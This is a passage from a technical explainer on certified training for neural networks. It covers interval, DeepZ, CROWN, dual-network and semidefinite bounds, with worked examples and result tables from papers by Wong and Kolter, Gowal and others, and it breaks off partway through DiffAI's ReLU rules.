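# Certified training with convex relaxations, and why tighter bounds often train worse networks

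## Certified training and the bounds it rests on

Certified training methods train a neural network so that a program can later prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. Researchers developed them mainly on image classifiers, in response to adversarial examples, which are images that look almost identical to ordinary ones but that the network misclassifies. The proof relies on a bound, a number that the network's loss cannot exceed for any input change within set limits, and training lowers that number. Some ways of computing the bound are more precise than others, and much of the research concerns which to use.

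Most of these networks alternate affine and ReLU layers. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b (convolutions are a special case). A ReLU layer replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). The last affine layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

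### The worst-case loss

For an image x with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the perturbation set contains every image in which no pixel differs from its value in x by more than ε, the perturbation radius. Typical values of ε are 0.1 or 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 8/255 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a set models what an attacker may do and does not fully capture which images look alike to people. It is useful because it makes the attacker's power explicit.

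Ordinary training minimises the average of a loss, nearly always cross-entropy. For logits z and correct class t it is

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zₜ)), with the sum over all wrong classes i.

The loss L depends only on the differences between the logits. It is close to zero when the correct logit is much larger than all the others, and it grows as any wrong logit approaches the correct one. Training for robustness replaces this loss with the worst-case loss, the largest value L takes over the perturbation set. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024), for example, sets out the resulting two-level problem, with an inner search for the worst input and an outer search for weights that keep the loss low even on that input.

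The inner search is the hard part. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for it. The difficulty comes from not knowing which ReLUs pass their input through and which output zero. Once that pattern is fixed, the whole network is one affine function whose maximum is easy to find, but n undecided ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Checking every input is also impractical. Singh, Gehr and colleagues observed in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019) that an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

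Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that a network is robust or finds a counterexample. One such verifier, Reluplex, splits on a ReLU by assuming that it is on or off, and backtracks if the assumption leads to a contradiction. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex can take several hours on a single example for a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. That may be practical for checking a finished network, but training would have to repeat the computation for every image at every step. Training therefore has to approximate the worst-case loss from below or above.

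Adversarial training approximates the worst-case loss from below. At each step, an attack searches the perturbation set for an input with high loss, and training then updates the weights to lower the loss there. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and moves them back whenever they leave the set. The input PGD finds is always in the set, so its loss can't exceed the worst case, but it can fall short. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an MNIST digit that a small network still classifies as an eight after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that the network classifies as a two.

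Certified training approximates the worst-case loss with an upper bound. If the bound is small, the true worst-case loss is small too, and no stronger attack can push the loss above the bound. The corresponding metric is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at radius ε. It depends on the verifier as well as the network, since a weak verifier will miss proofs that a strong one finds. The true share of robust inputs lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

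That gap can be very large when a network has never trained against a bound. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional MNIST network against PGD at ε = 0.3. It withstood the attack on 91.0% of test images, but the best of five bounding methods could certify only 11.9%. These figures don't show how many of the images that withstood the attack but were not certified are vulnerable. When they trained the same architecture on the bounds themselves, certified accuracy was between 69.8% and 86.8%, depending on the bound. Ordinary training does worse. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) report an MNIST network with 98.93% accuracy on clean images for which their method could not certify a single test image at ε = 0.1. Most of that failure reflects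 actual vulnerability, since PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 18.32%.

### From a bound to a training loss

As the input ranges over the perturbation set, the logits of a network with several layers form a set that is not convex. Wong and Kolter enclose it in a larger convex set, called a convex relaxation, over which maximisation is easy. The larger set must contain all the logits that permitted inputs produce, but it may also contain others. Any conclusion that holds throughout the larger set therefore holds for the network, which makes the method sound. A failed proof is inconclusive, because the point that violates the property may be one that no permitted input produces.

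Suppose that a relaxation yields, for each wrong class i, a number dᵢ that the difference zᵢ − zₜ cannot exceed anywhere in the perturbation set. Cross-entropy rises with each of these differences. Putting dᵢ in place of zᵢ − zₜ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

L_cert = ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ)).

If every dᵢ is negative, the correct logit stays the largest throughout and the image counts as certified. With two classes, d = −2 gives a loss of 0.13 and d = 3 gives a loss of 3.05. Wong and Kolter proved the general statement for any loss that is monotonic and does not change when all logits shift by the same amount. They obtain the bounds from a "dual network", which resembles the pass that computes gradients. Standard software can differentiate the steps from weights to dᵢ, so gradient descent can minimise L_cert much as it minimises an ordinary loss.

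One can compute dᵢ by bounding each logit separately and subtracting the lower bound of the correct logit from the upper bound of the wrong one. It is better to merge the subtraction into the last affine layer, as Gowal and colleagues do, and bound the difference directly. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 1, the correct logit is h + 1 and the wrong one is h. Bounded separately, the logits lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1], which only shows that the difference is at most 0. With the subtraction merged, h cancels and the difference is exactly −1. Much of the gap between crude and precise relaxations comes from this same effect deeper inside the network.

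### Interval bounds

The simplest relaxation, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps one lower and one upper number per neuron and passes them forward layer by layer. For an affine layer it is convenient to describe the incoming intervals by their centres μ and radii r. The outgoing ones are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix with every weight made positive. The new interval is [μ′ − r′, μ′ + r′]. For a neuron that computes 2p − 3q + 1, with p in [0, 1] and q in [−1, 1], the centre is 2 and the radius 1 + 3 = 4, so the neuron lies in [−2, 6]. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to both ends: [l, u] becomes [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)], here [0, 6].

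Gowal and colleagues estimate that computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. For one affine layer over a box of inputs, each neuron's interval is exact. The bounds become loose when a later layer combines several neurons, because the calculation uses each neuron's extreme value independently, even when no single input could produce all those extremes at once.

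### Linear bounds on an unstable ReLU

Tighter relaxations capture how neurons depend on one another by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of constants. Affine layers then need no approximation, and neither do many ReLUs. Let x be the input of a ReLU, y its output, and l and u the lower and upper bounds on x. The ReLU is stable if l ≥ 0, in which case y = x, or if u ≤ 0, in which case y = 0. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and no single line matches its graph over that range because the graph bends at x = 0.

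The smallest convex set around the kinked graph is a triangle with three sides:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The upper side is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. To stay fast, the common methods replace the two lower sides with a single line, since the number of constraints could otherwise grow too large as the analysis moves through the layers. The methods differ in which lower line they use.

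DeepZ uses a line parallel to the upper side. With λ = u/(u − l), its bounds are

λx ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l).

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced this relaxation and derives the slope by finding the parallelogram of least area that contains the graph. The area is −l·u when the slope is λ and larger for any other slope. Wong and Kolter's method (CAP), Fast-Lin and Neurify derive the same bounds in other ways.

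CROWN keeps the upper line and chooses the lower one case by case:

y ≥ 0 if u < −l, and y ≥ x if u > −l.

Zhang and colleagues note that any lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 would be sound. They use only slopes 0 and 1, choosing whichever minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, uses the same rule except at a tie, u = −l, where CROWN as published takes slope 1 and DeepPoly takes slope 0.

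### Back-substitution

These lines bound a neuron in terms of its immediate input. What training needs is a bound on the final output in terms of the image, and back-substitution supplies it by working from the output towards the input. For an upper bound the steps are:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLU outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each ReLU output with its upper line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative. Either replacement can only raise the sum.
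3. The sum now involves the inputs of those ReLUs. Write each one out as the affine function of the layer before that it is, and collect terms. Contributions that reach the same neuron by different paths add up or cancel here.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the pixels remain, in an expression p·x + q.
5. Maximise over the perturbation set. Each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the expression, so the maximum is p·x₀ + q + ε(|p₁| + … + |pₙ|), where x₀ is the original image.

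The same procedure gives a lower bound if the two lines are swapped in step 2 and the pixels are moved the other way in step 5. The lines for an unstable ReLU require its l and u, so the procedure must first run for each hidden layer in turn, going back to the input each time. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of m²n³ operations, which is much more computation than two passes.

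### A worked example

A small network, taken from the first part of an example by Singh and colleagues, illustrates all three relaxations. It has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b), and the output s is their sum. The true range of s is [0, 2]. At a = −1 both neurons output zero, and at a = 1 they output 1 + b and 1 − b, which sum to 2 for any b.

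For a and b in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds both a + b and a − b by [−2, 2], so each ReLU output lies in [0, 2] and their sum in [0, 4]. The sum can't reach 4, because that would require a + b = 2 and a − b = 2 at once, which would make b both 1 and −1.

For DeepZ, l = −2 and u = 2 give λ = 1/2. The first neuron lies between (a + b)/2 and (a + b)/2 + 1, and the second between (a − b)/2 and (a − b)/2 + 1. The b terms cancel in the sum, leaving a ≤ s ≤ a + 2, which gives the range [−1, 3] for a in [−1, 1]. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound worsens to −1, even though a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative.

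CROWN uses the same upper lines, so its upper bound is also 3. Because u = −l, slopes 0 and 1 are tied for the lower lines. Under DeepPoly's convention the lower lines are then y ≥ 0, which gives the range [0, 3]. Slope 1 would give s ≥ (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a and the range [−2, 3].

To see how these ranges affect a training loss, suppose a two-class classifier takes s as input. In one version, the wrong logit minus the correct one is s − 3.5, and in another it is −0.5 − s. Both versions are actually robust.

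| Relaxation | Range of s | Bound on s − 3.5 | Loss | Bound on −0.5 − s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 2] | −1.5 | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | 0.5 | 0.97 | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| DeepZ | [−1, 3] | −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| CROWN, lower slope 0 | [0, 3] | −0.5 | 0.47 | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| CROWN, lower slope 1 | [−2, 3] | −0.5 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.70 |

DeepZ certifies the first version and fails on the second, and intervals do the opposite. Neither relaxation contains the other.

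### What "tighter" means

The closer a relaxation's bounds are to the true range of the network's outputs, the tighter it is. In the strict sense, one relaxation is tighter than another if its bounds are never looser, on any network and any input. The tighter one then certifies everything the looser one does. Few pairs meet this definition. Among the relaxations that Balauca and colleagues compare, the only such pair is intervals and the tighter hBox, a hybrid that is exact on affine layers and stable ReLUs. Even these two can give equal bounds, as they do on the network above, where both give [0, 4].

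CROWN and DeepZ also have no strict order, even without the tie in the example. Adding 0.1 to the input of both ReLUs gives l = −1.9 and u = 2.1, so CROWN chooses slope 1 under either convention. Its lower bound on the output is then −1.8, compared with about −0.95 for DeepZ and 0 for intervals. CROWN chooses the slope that minimises an area at each neuron separately, but a smaller area at every neuron does not guarantee a better bound at the output.

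On realistic networks, some relaxations are nonetheless clearly tighter on average. Zhang and colleagues computed the radius up to which they could certify each of 100 images. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's average radius was 26% larger than that of Fast-Lin, which computes the same bounds as DeepZ. Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness by trying to certify a normally trained MNIST network on the test images at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07, then computing the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Certifying every image at every radius would score 7. Intervals scored 0.73, DeepZ 3.00 and CROWN 3.36. The order was the same in seven further experiments with other datasets, architectures and training methods, none of which used a relaxation.

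Experiments from 2018 onwards often found that using tighter bounds as the training loss produced worse networks. It was natural to expect the opposite, because a tighter bound lies closer to the true worst-case loss, so minimising it should give a better network. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they expected their more precise bounds to improve the robustness of trained networks.

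## Training through the dual of a linear program, 2017–2018

The earliest certified training methods used relaxations tighter than intervals. Such a relaxation creates an optimisation problem for every image and every wrong class, and solving all of these at each training step would take far too long. The methods of 2017 and 2018 instead use duality, which replaces the search for an exact maximum with a bound that is quick to compute. Later methods have outperformed them, and Balauca and colleagues note that by 2024 the leading ones built on interval bounds.

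### From reachable outputs to a linear program

Wong and Kolter call the set of logit vectors that permitted images can produce the adversarial polytope. For a network with m affine layers, let hᵢ be the values that layer i computes and yᵢ the outputs of the ReLUs that follow it:

hᵢ = Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and yᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ).

Here y₀ is the perturbed image and hₘ the vector of logits. To certify an image x against one wrong class, we need the largest value that the wrong logit minus the correct one can take. The affine layers and the limits on the pixels are already linear constraints, and so are the stable ReLUs. If we replace each unstable ReLU with its triangle, everything becomes linear, and the reachable set grows into a convex one, the convex outer adversarial polytope. The problem is then:

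maximise cᵀhₘ, subject to

- x − ε ≤ y₀ ≤ x + ε for every pixel,
- hᵢ = Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ for every affine layer,
- y = h for every ReLU with l ≥ 0, and y = 0 for every ReLU with u ≤ 0,
- y ≥ 0, y ≥ h and (u − l)y ≤ u(h − l) for every unstable ReLU.

The vector c has a 1 for the wrong class, a −1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Wong and Kolter minimise the opposite difference, which only reverses the signs. A linear program is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

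Standard solvers can find the maximum, but the program has variables for every neuron in the network, and with ten classes there are nine programs per image. Training would require solving them again after every weight update.

### Why any dual solution is a valid bound

One can bound the maximum of a linear program without finding it, by adding up multiples of its constraints. Take the small network from the previous section, with inputs a and b between −1 and 1 and output s = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b). The upper sides of its two triangles are

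y₁ ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 and y₂ ≤ (a − b)/2 + 1.

Their sum is s ≤ a + 2, and adding the constraint a ≤ 1 gives s ≤ 3. Any point that satisfies the constraints also satisfies their sum, so s is at most 3 everywhere in the relaxed set.

The multipliers, all equal to 1 in this case, are called dual variables. They are feasible if no inequality has a negative multiplier and if the variables cancel so that only the objective and a constant remain. Every feasible choice gives a valid upper bound. The dual problem is to find the lowest such bound, which equals the linear program's maximum. In the example that maximum is 3, since the point a = 1, b = 0, y₁ = y₂ = 1.5 satisfies all the constraints. The true maximum of s is 2, and no choice of dual variables can close this gap, because it comes from the triangle relaxation.

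Training therefore does not require solving the linear program. A quick rule for choosing feasible dual variables is enough, and a poor rule only loosens the bound.

### The dual network

Wong and Kolter show that such a rule takes the form of a backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. It starts at the logits with νₘ = c. For each earlier layer it multiplies by the transposed weight matrix, as backpropagation does when it computes gradients:

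ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀνᵢ₊₁.

It then passes each entry of ν̂ᵢ back through the corresponding ReLU:

- ν = ν̂ if the ReLU has l ≥ 0,
- ν = 0 if it has u ≤ 0,
- ν = ν̂·u/(u − l) if it is unstable and ν̂ is positive,
- ν = αν̂ if it is unstable and ν̂ is negative, for any α between 0 and 1.

Backpropagation also multiplies by 1 at a ReLU that is on and by 0 at one that is off, so only the unstable ReLUs make a difference. The last step gives a vector ν̂₀ with one entry per pixel. The bound is then

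d = xᵀν̂₀ + ε(|ν̂₀,₁| + … + |ν̂₀,ₙ|) + Σ bᵢᵀνᵢ + Σ |l|·max(ν, 0),

where the third term runs over all affine layers and the last over all unstable ReLUs. This is the number dᵢ that enters the certified loss.

The formula is back-substitution in another notation, because each entry of ν is a neuron's weight in the running sum. The first and third terms add up to the value of the resulting linear function at the original image, without the constants from the upper lines. The second term is the most that the perturbation can add, which happens when every pixel moves by ε in the worse direction. The last term collects the constants, which arise because the upper line of an unstable ReLU crosses the vertical axis above zero. Only this term comes directly from relaxing the ReLUs, and it vanishes if they are all stable. In the small network, both unstable ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so ν is 1/2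 at each of them and ν̂₀ = (1, 0). The four terms are 0, 1, 0 and 2, which again gives 3.

### The free slope α

α appears because the triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ h. When an unstable ReLU enters the sum with a negative weight, the bound requires a lower limit on its output. The dual variables can split that weight between the two sides in any proportion, and assigning a share α to y ≥ h gives the single lower line y ≥ αh. Each unstable ReLU has its own α.

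Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l), the slope of the upper side, which yields the DeepZ bounds. The backward pass then multiplies positive and negative entries by the same number, so the entire pass is linear and can process many neurons at once. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show that the same algorithm gives the CROWN bounds if α switches between 0 and 1 by CROWN's rule.

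The best α depends on the rest of the network. For the lower bound on s in the small network, the dual network gives s ≥ −2·max(α₁, α₂), which is exact when both slopes are 0. A slope of 0 is not best for a network with one input h between −1 and 1 and the output ½ReLU(h + 1) − ReLU(h). The first ReLU is stable, so only the second needs a slope α, and the upper bound on the output is ½ + |½ − α|. This bound is exact at α = ½ and twice as large at α = 0 or α = 1.

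One can also search for the best slopes α by gradient descent, as *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does for verification. For fixed l and u, the best α makes the dual bound equal to the maximum of the linear program. But l and u in later layers depend on the slopes chosen in earlier layers, so adjusting those slopes as well can give a tighter bound than the linear program with fixed l and u.

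How much fixing α loosens the bound depends on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly, for every hidden neuron as well as the output, in experiments that used more than 22 CPU-years. They also proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can do better than these exact solutions. On MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.1, the exact solutions raised certified accuracy from 81.68% to 82.76% for a network trained on the fixed-α bound, and from 28.66% to 38.41% for one trained against PGD. A complete verifier put the true share of robust images at 85.55% for the first network and certified 65.63% for the second, where it ran out of time on some images. A better α could therefore improve the certificates of the PGD-trained network considerably, but could add little for the network that had already adapted to the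 fixed α.

### Layer bounds and their cost

Like back-substitution, the dual network requires l and u for every hidden neuron, so Wong and Kolter compute these layer by layer with the same dual bound. To bound a neuron, they use a dual network that ends at that neuron's layer and starts from a vector whose only nonzero entry is 1 for the upper bound or −1 for the lower.

Because the pass is linear, the algorithm can handle all the neurons of a layer as one matrix and extend it layer by layer. Most of the computation goes into a forward pass for every input pixel (784 for MNIST) and an additional pass for every unstable ReLU, starting from its own layer. In the worst case, the total computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Training the MNIST network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) took about five hours on one graphics card. Wong and Kolter put this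 at between two and three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

### What the first networks achieved

Their MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. After training at ε = 0.1, it misclassified 1.80% of clean test images, and no attack within that radius could raise the error above 5.82%, so its certified accuracy was 94.18%. They repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and HAR (smartphone sensor recordings of human activities).

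| Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, trained on the bound | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.93% | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.64% | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 95.05% | 92.20% | 78.48% | 78.10% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 83.99% | 79.62% | 66.26% | 59.33% |

The last three columns show results for the networks trained on the bound. On MNIST, certified accuracy is within two percentage points of accuracy under attack, so the bound is nearly tight there. The trained network had few unstable ReLUs in any layer, and about 90% of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer were always off. Many convolutional filters had weights close to zero, and in some filters every weight was close to zero. Wong and Kolter attribute this sparsity to the second term of the bound, which penalises the sum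 of the absolute values in ν̂₀. This penalty may also explain some of the loss of clean accuracy, which exceeded 12 points on Fashion-MNIST.

Training was sensitive to the starting weights. With some random seeds, the MNIST network failed to converge when ε was 0.1 from the beginning. It converged with all of those seeds when ε started at 0.05 and increased in equal steps over the first 50 epochs. This schedule was an early form of the ramp-up that became standard in certified training.

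In an appendix, Wong and Kolter compared their polytope with plain interval bounds, computed layer by layer, and concluded that the intervals were of little use for robust classification. On an untrained network with random weights, four hidden layers, two inputs and ε = 0.05, the first logit could only take values between 1.81 and 1.85. The polytope gave close to that range, but the intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47. Wong and Kolter did not train a network on the interval bounds.

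### The semidefinite bound

At about the same time, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained on a different convex relaxation. It applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. Let f be the wrong logit minus the correct one, so that f(x) = vᵀReLU(Wx), where v is the difference between the two classes' output weights. Within the perturbation set, f can rise above f(x) by at most ε times the largest sum of absolute gradient entries found anywhere in that set. The gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where s records the slope of each ReLU, 0 or 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let every entry of s range freely over [0, 1], whether or not some permitted image produces that combination. The bound becomes

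f(x) + ε·max tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s, over s in [0, 1]ᵐ and t in [−1, 1]ⁿ,

where m now stands for the number of hidden neurons and n for the number of pixels. The vector t is there to turn the sum of absolute values into a maximum.

This maximum is still hard to compute, because the objective contains products of variables. The problem resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard graph problem, and its relaxation follows the standard one for MAXCUT. The relaxation rescales s to [−1, 1] and stacks 1, t and s in a vector w, which makes the objective linear in the matrix P = wwᵀ. It then allows P to be any positive semidefinite matrix (a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues) whose diagonal entries are at most 1. The result is a convex problem called a semidefinite program.

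Duality makes training practical here too. Any value of the dual variables gives a valid bound, so Raghunathan and colleagues update them by gradient descent along with the weights. Most of the computation in each step goes into finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix for each pair of classes. The semidefinite program does not depend on the image, so one solution per pair of classes works for the whole dataset, whereas the linear program's triangles must be fitted to each image. The semidefinite bound therefore does not account for which ReLUs are stable near a particular image.

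Their network, with 500 hidden neurons, reached a certified accuracy of 65% on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The difference from the 94.18% of Wong and Kolter comes largely from the architecture, since the linear programming method also works for deeper and convolutional networks. For a fairer comparison, Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same shape as the semidefinite one, and Raghunathan and colleagues evaluated both networks with both bounds:

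| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Certified with the semidefinite bound | Certified with the linear programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| Trained on the linear programming bound | 78% | 7% | 74% |

Each bound certified almost nothing on the network trained with the other, even though both networks resisted attack well. A bound's quality on one network is therefore weak evidence of its quality on another. Training finds weights for which its own bound is tight, and a different relaxation may not be tight on those weights.

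*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later gave a tighter semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth. The relaxation produced meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it.

### Random projections

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) extended the linear programming method to larger networks by removing its quadratic growth in computation. It used randomized estimates for the two terms of the bound that took the most computation. The first term is the sum of absolute values in ν̂₀. Computing it exactly for all the neurons in a layer requires forming a large matrix, with one pass through the dual network for every pixel.

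The estimate uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. Let v be a vector and R a vector of independent standard Cauchy numbers. The product vᵀR is distributed like a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by |v₁| + … + |vₙ|. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number has a median of 1, so the median of |vᵀR| over several random draws of R approximates this sum. Because the dual network is linear, passing a few random vectors through it gives the products without forming v. The second expensive term, the sum of |l|·max(ν, 0), can be estimated in the same way, since max(ν, 0) = (|ν| + ν)/2. The random vectors are used to estimate the part with |ν|, and one further pass computes the part with ν.

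With a fixed number of random vectors, the time and memory needed grow only in proportion to the size of the network. On a single convolutional layer, the exact computation ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate handled more than four million in under a second. An estimate can fall below the true value, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. The certificates are unaffected, because Wong and colleagues compute the bound exactly at test time, when there are no gradients to store. On a small MNIST network, certified accuracy was 95.52% with exact training and 95.01% with 50 random vectors.

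They also derived a separate dual step for each kind of operation, so software can assemble a network's dual automatically. This extended the method to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

Their other addition was the cascade, a sequence of networks in which each trains only on the images that the earlier ones failed to certify. At test time, the first network that can certify its own prediction supplies the answer. They added the cascade because single networks were over-regularised. The penalty in the bound had driven many of the networks' weights to exactly zero, leaving much of their capacity unused.

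| Dataset | ε | Network | Clean, single | Certified, single | Clean, cascade | Certified, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Small | 98.63% | 95.01% | 96.87% | 96.87% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Large | 98.92% | 96.33% | 96.82% | 96.58% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Small | 85.13% | 56.90% | 66.36% | 66.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Residual | 68.28% | 53.89% | 64.07% | 63.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Residual | 28.67% | 21.78% | 29.23% | 29.05% |

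Cascades produced the headline figures of at most 3.1% error on MNIST and 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Results were much weaker at the larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the single residual network classified fewer than a third of clean images correctly. Extra capacity did not reliably help. At that radius, the large convolutional network certified 16.57% of images and the small one 20.75%.

### Learned dual variables

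In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) reduced computation in another way, by training a second network, the verifier, to choose the dual variables. During training, the verifier receives the correct label and the activations of the classifier, called the predictor, and outputs the dual variables. They trained both networks together to lower a weighted combination of the ordinary loss and the resulting bound.

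Dvijotham and colleagues attach multipliers only to the equations that link one layer to the next, and keep interval bounds on every layer as side conditions. Multipliers of equations may have any sign, so every possible output of the learned verifier is feasible. Poor multipliers make the bound loose but still correct, which is why a learned component can be used in a proof. For given multipliers, the remaining maximisation splits into a separate small problem for each layer, which has a closed-form solution for most common layers. The method therefore also covers activation functions other than the ReLU.

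The method reached a certified accuracy of 95.56% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, compared with 94.18% for Wong and Kolter, and 62.44% on SVHN at ε = 0.01, compared with their 59.33%. On MNIST, it matched their result in 6 minutes and reached its own best in 20 minutes. Dvijotham and colleagues estimate a speed-up of roughly 25 times after allowing for a faster graphics card. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, slightly below 8/255, certified accuracy was 26.67% and clean accuracy was 48.64%.

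They also compared several verifier designs. The simplest sets every dual variable to zero, which reduces the bound to interval bounds on the separate logits, without even merging the final subtraction into the last layer. With all the weight in the training loss on the bound, this version certified 95.00% of MNIST images, compared with 95.56% for the best learned verifier. The figures were 27.79% and 29.21% on CIFAR-10, and 54.08% and 58.48% on SVHN. The best learned verifier certified more images on all three datasets, but the gap was less than 1.5 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

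## Training on zonotopes with DiffAI, 2018–2019

DiffAI, a training system from ETH Zurich, pushes a whole set of inputs forward through the network one layer at a time and trains on the resulting set, whereas the dual methods bound the maximum of an optimisation problem. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) presented several ways to carry such a set through a ReLU, balancing precision against computation.

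### Abstract interpretation

The underlying theory comes from program analysis. Cousot and Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a way to prove facts about all the runs of a program without executing each one. It has three ingredients:

- An abstract domain is a family of sets that a computer can store as a list of numbers, such as all boxes.
- The concretisation γ turns a stored description d into the set γ(d) that it stands for.
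- An abstract transformer T# imitates an operation T on descriptions. It is sound if T(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(T#(d)), meaning that the new description covers everything T can produce from the old set.

The composition of sound transformers is also sound. If a network applies T and then S, the true outputs S(T(γ(d))) lie inside S(γ(T#(d))), which lies inside γ(S#(T#(d))). One rule per type of layer is therefore enough to analyse a network of any depth. The analysis starts from a description of the perturbation set and ends with a set that contains every reachable logit vector. DiffAI's transformers consist of ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to shrink or move that set.

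### Boxes and zonotopes

Interval bounds are the simplest case, and in this literature they go by the name Box. A box has a centre μ and a radius r for each neuron, and contains the points

xᵢ = μᵢ + rᵢvᵢ, with every vᵢ between −1 and 1.

Each neuron has its own vᵢ, so a box can't express any connection between two neurons. A zonotope can, because its neurons share their error terms e₁, …, eₘ:

xᵢ = μᵢ + Eᵢ₁e₁ + … + Eᵢₘeₘ, with every eⱼ between −1 and 1.

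The interval of neuron i is μᵢ ± (|Eᵢ₁| + … + |Eᵢₘ|). The perturbation set of an image is a zonotope with one error term per pixel, each with coefficient ε.

An affine layer loses nothing in this domain. Applied to the point μ + Ee, it gives

W(μ + Ee) + b = (Wμ + b) + (WE)e,

which is again a zonotope, with the same error terms ranging over the same values. In the small network from the first section, the inputs a and b become e₁ and e₂, and the first layer computes p = e₁ + e₂ and q = e₁ − e₂. The pairs (p, q) form a diamond of area 8, which the zonotope describes exactly. The box around it is a square of area 16. If the next layer adds the two neurons, the zonotope gives p + q = 2e₁ and the correct range [−2, 2], but the box gives [−4, 4].

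Back-substitution captures the same cancellation by working backwards from the output. A zonotope instead carries the necessary information forward, which requires storing m numbers for each neuron. On MNIST, the pixels alone contribute 784 error terms, and each unstable ReLU may add another.

Later papers also use zonotopes. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) trains on them and measures the size of an output set by the Frobenius norm of E, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, because the volume takes too much computation. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes to verify networks.

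### Four rules for an unstable ReLU

A stable ReLU is easy: the zonotope keeps the neuron's row if the input is never negative, and replaces it with zeros if the input is never positive. An unstable ReLU bends the set, and the result is no longer a zonotope. An earlier verifier by Gehr and colleagues handled this with a general-purpose operation that joins two zonotopes into one. Singh and colleagues, who developed DeepZ, describe that approach as slow and imprecise. The DiffAI rules change only the row of the neuron concerned. For an input x between l and u and an output y, they are:

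- zBox keeps the range of the output and discards its dependence on x, so that 0 ≤ y ≤ u.
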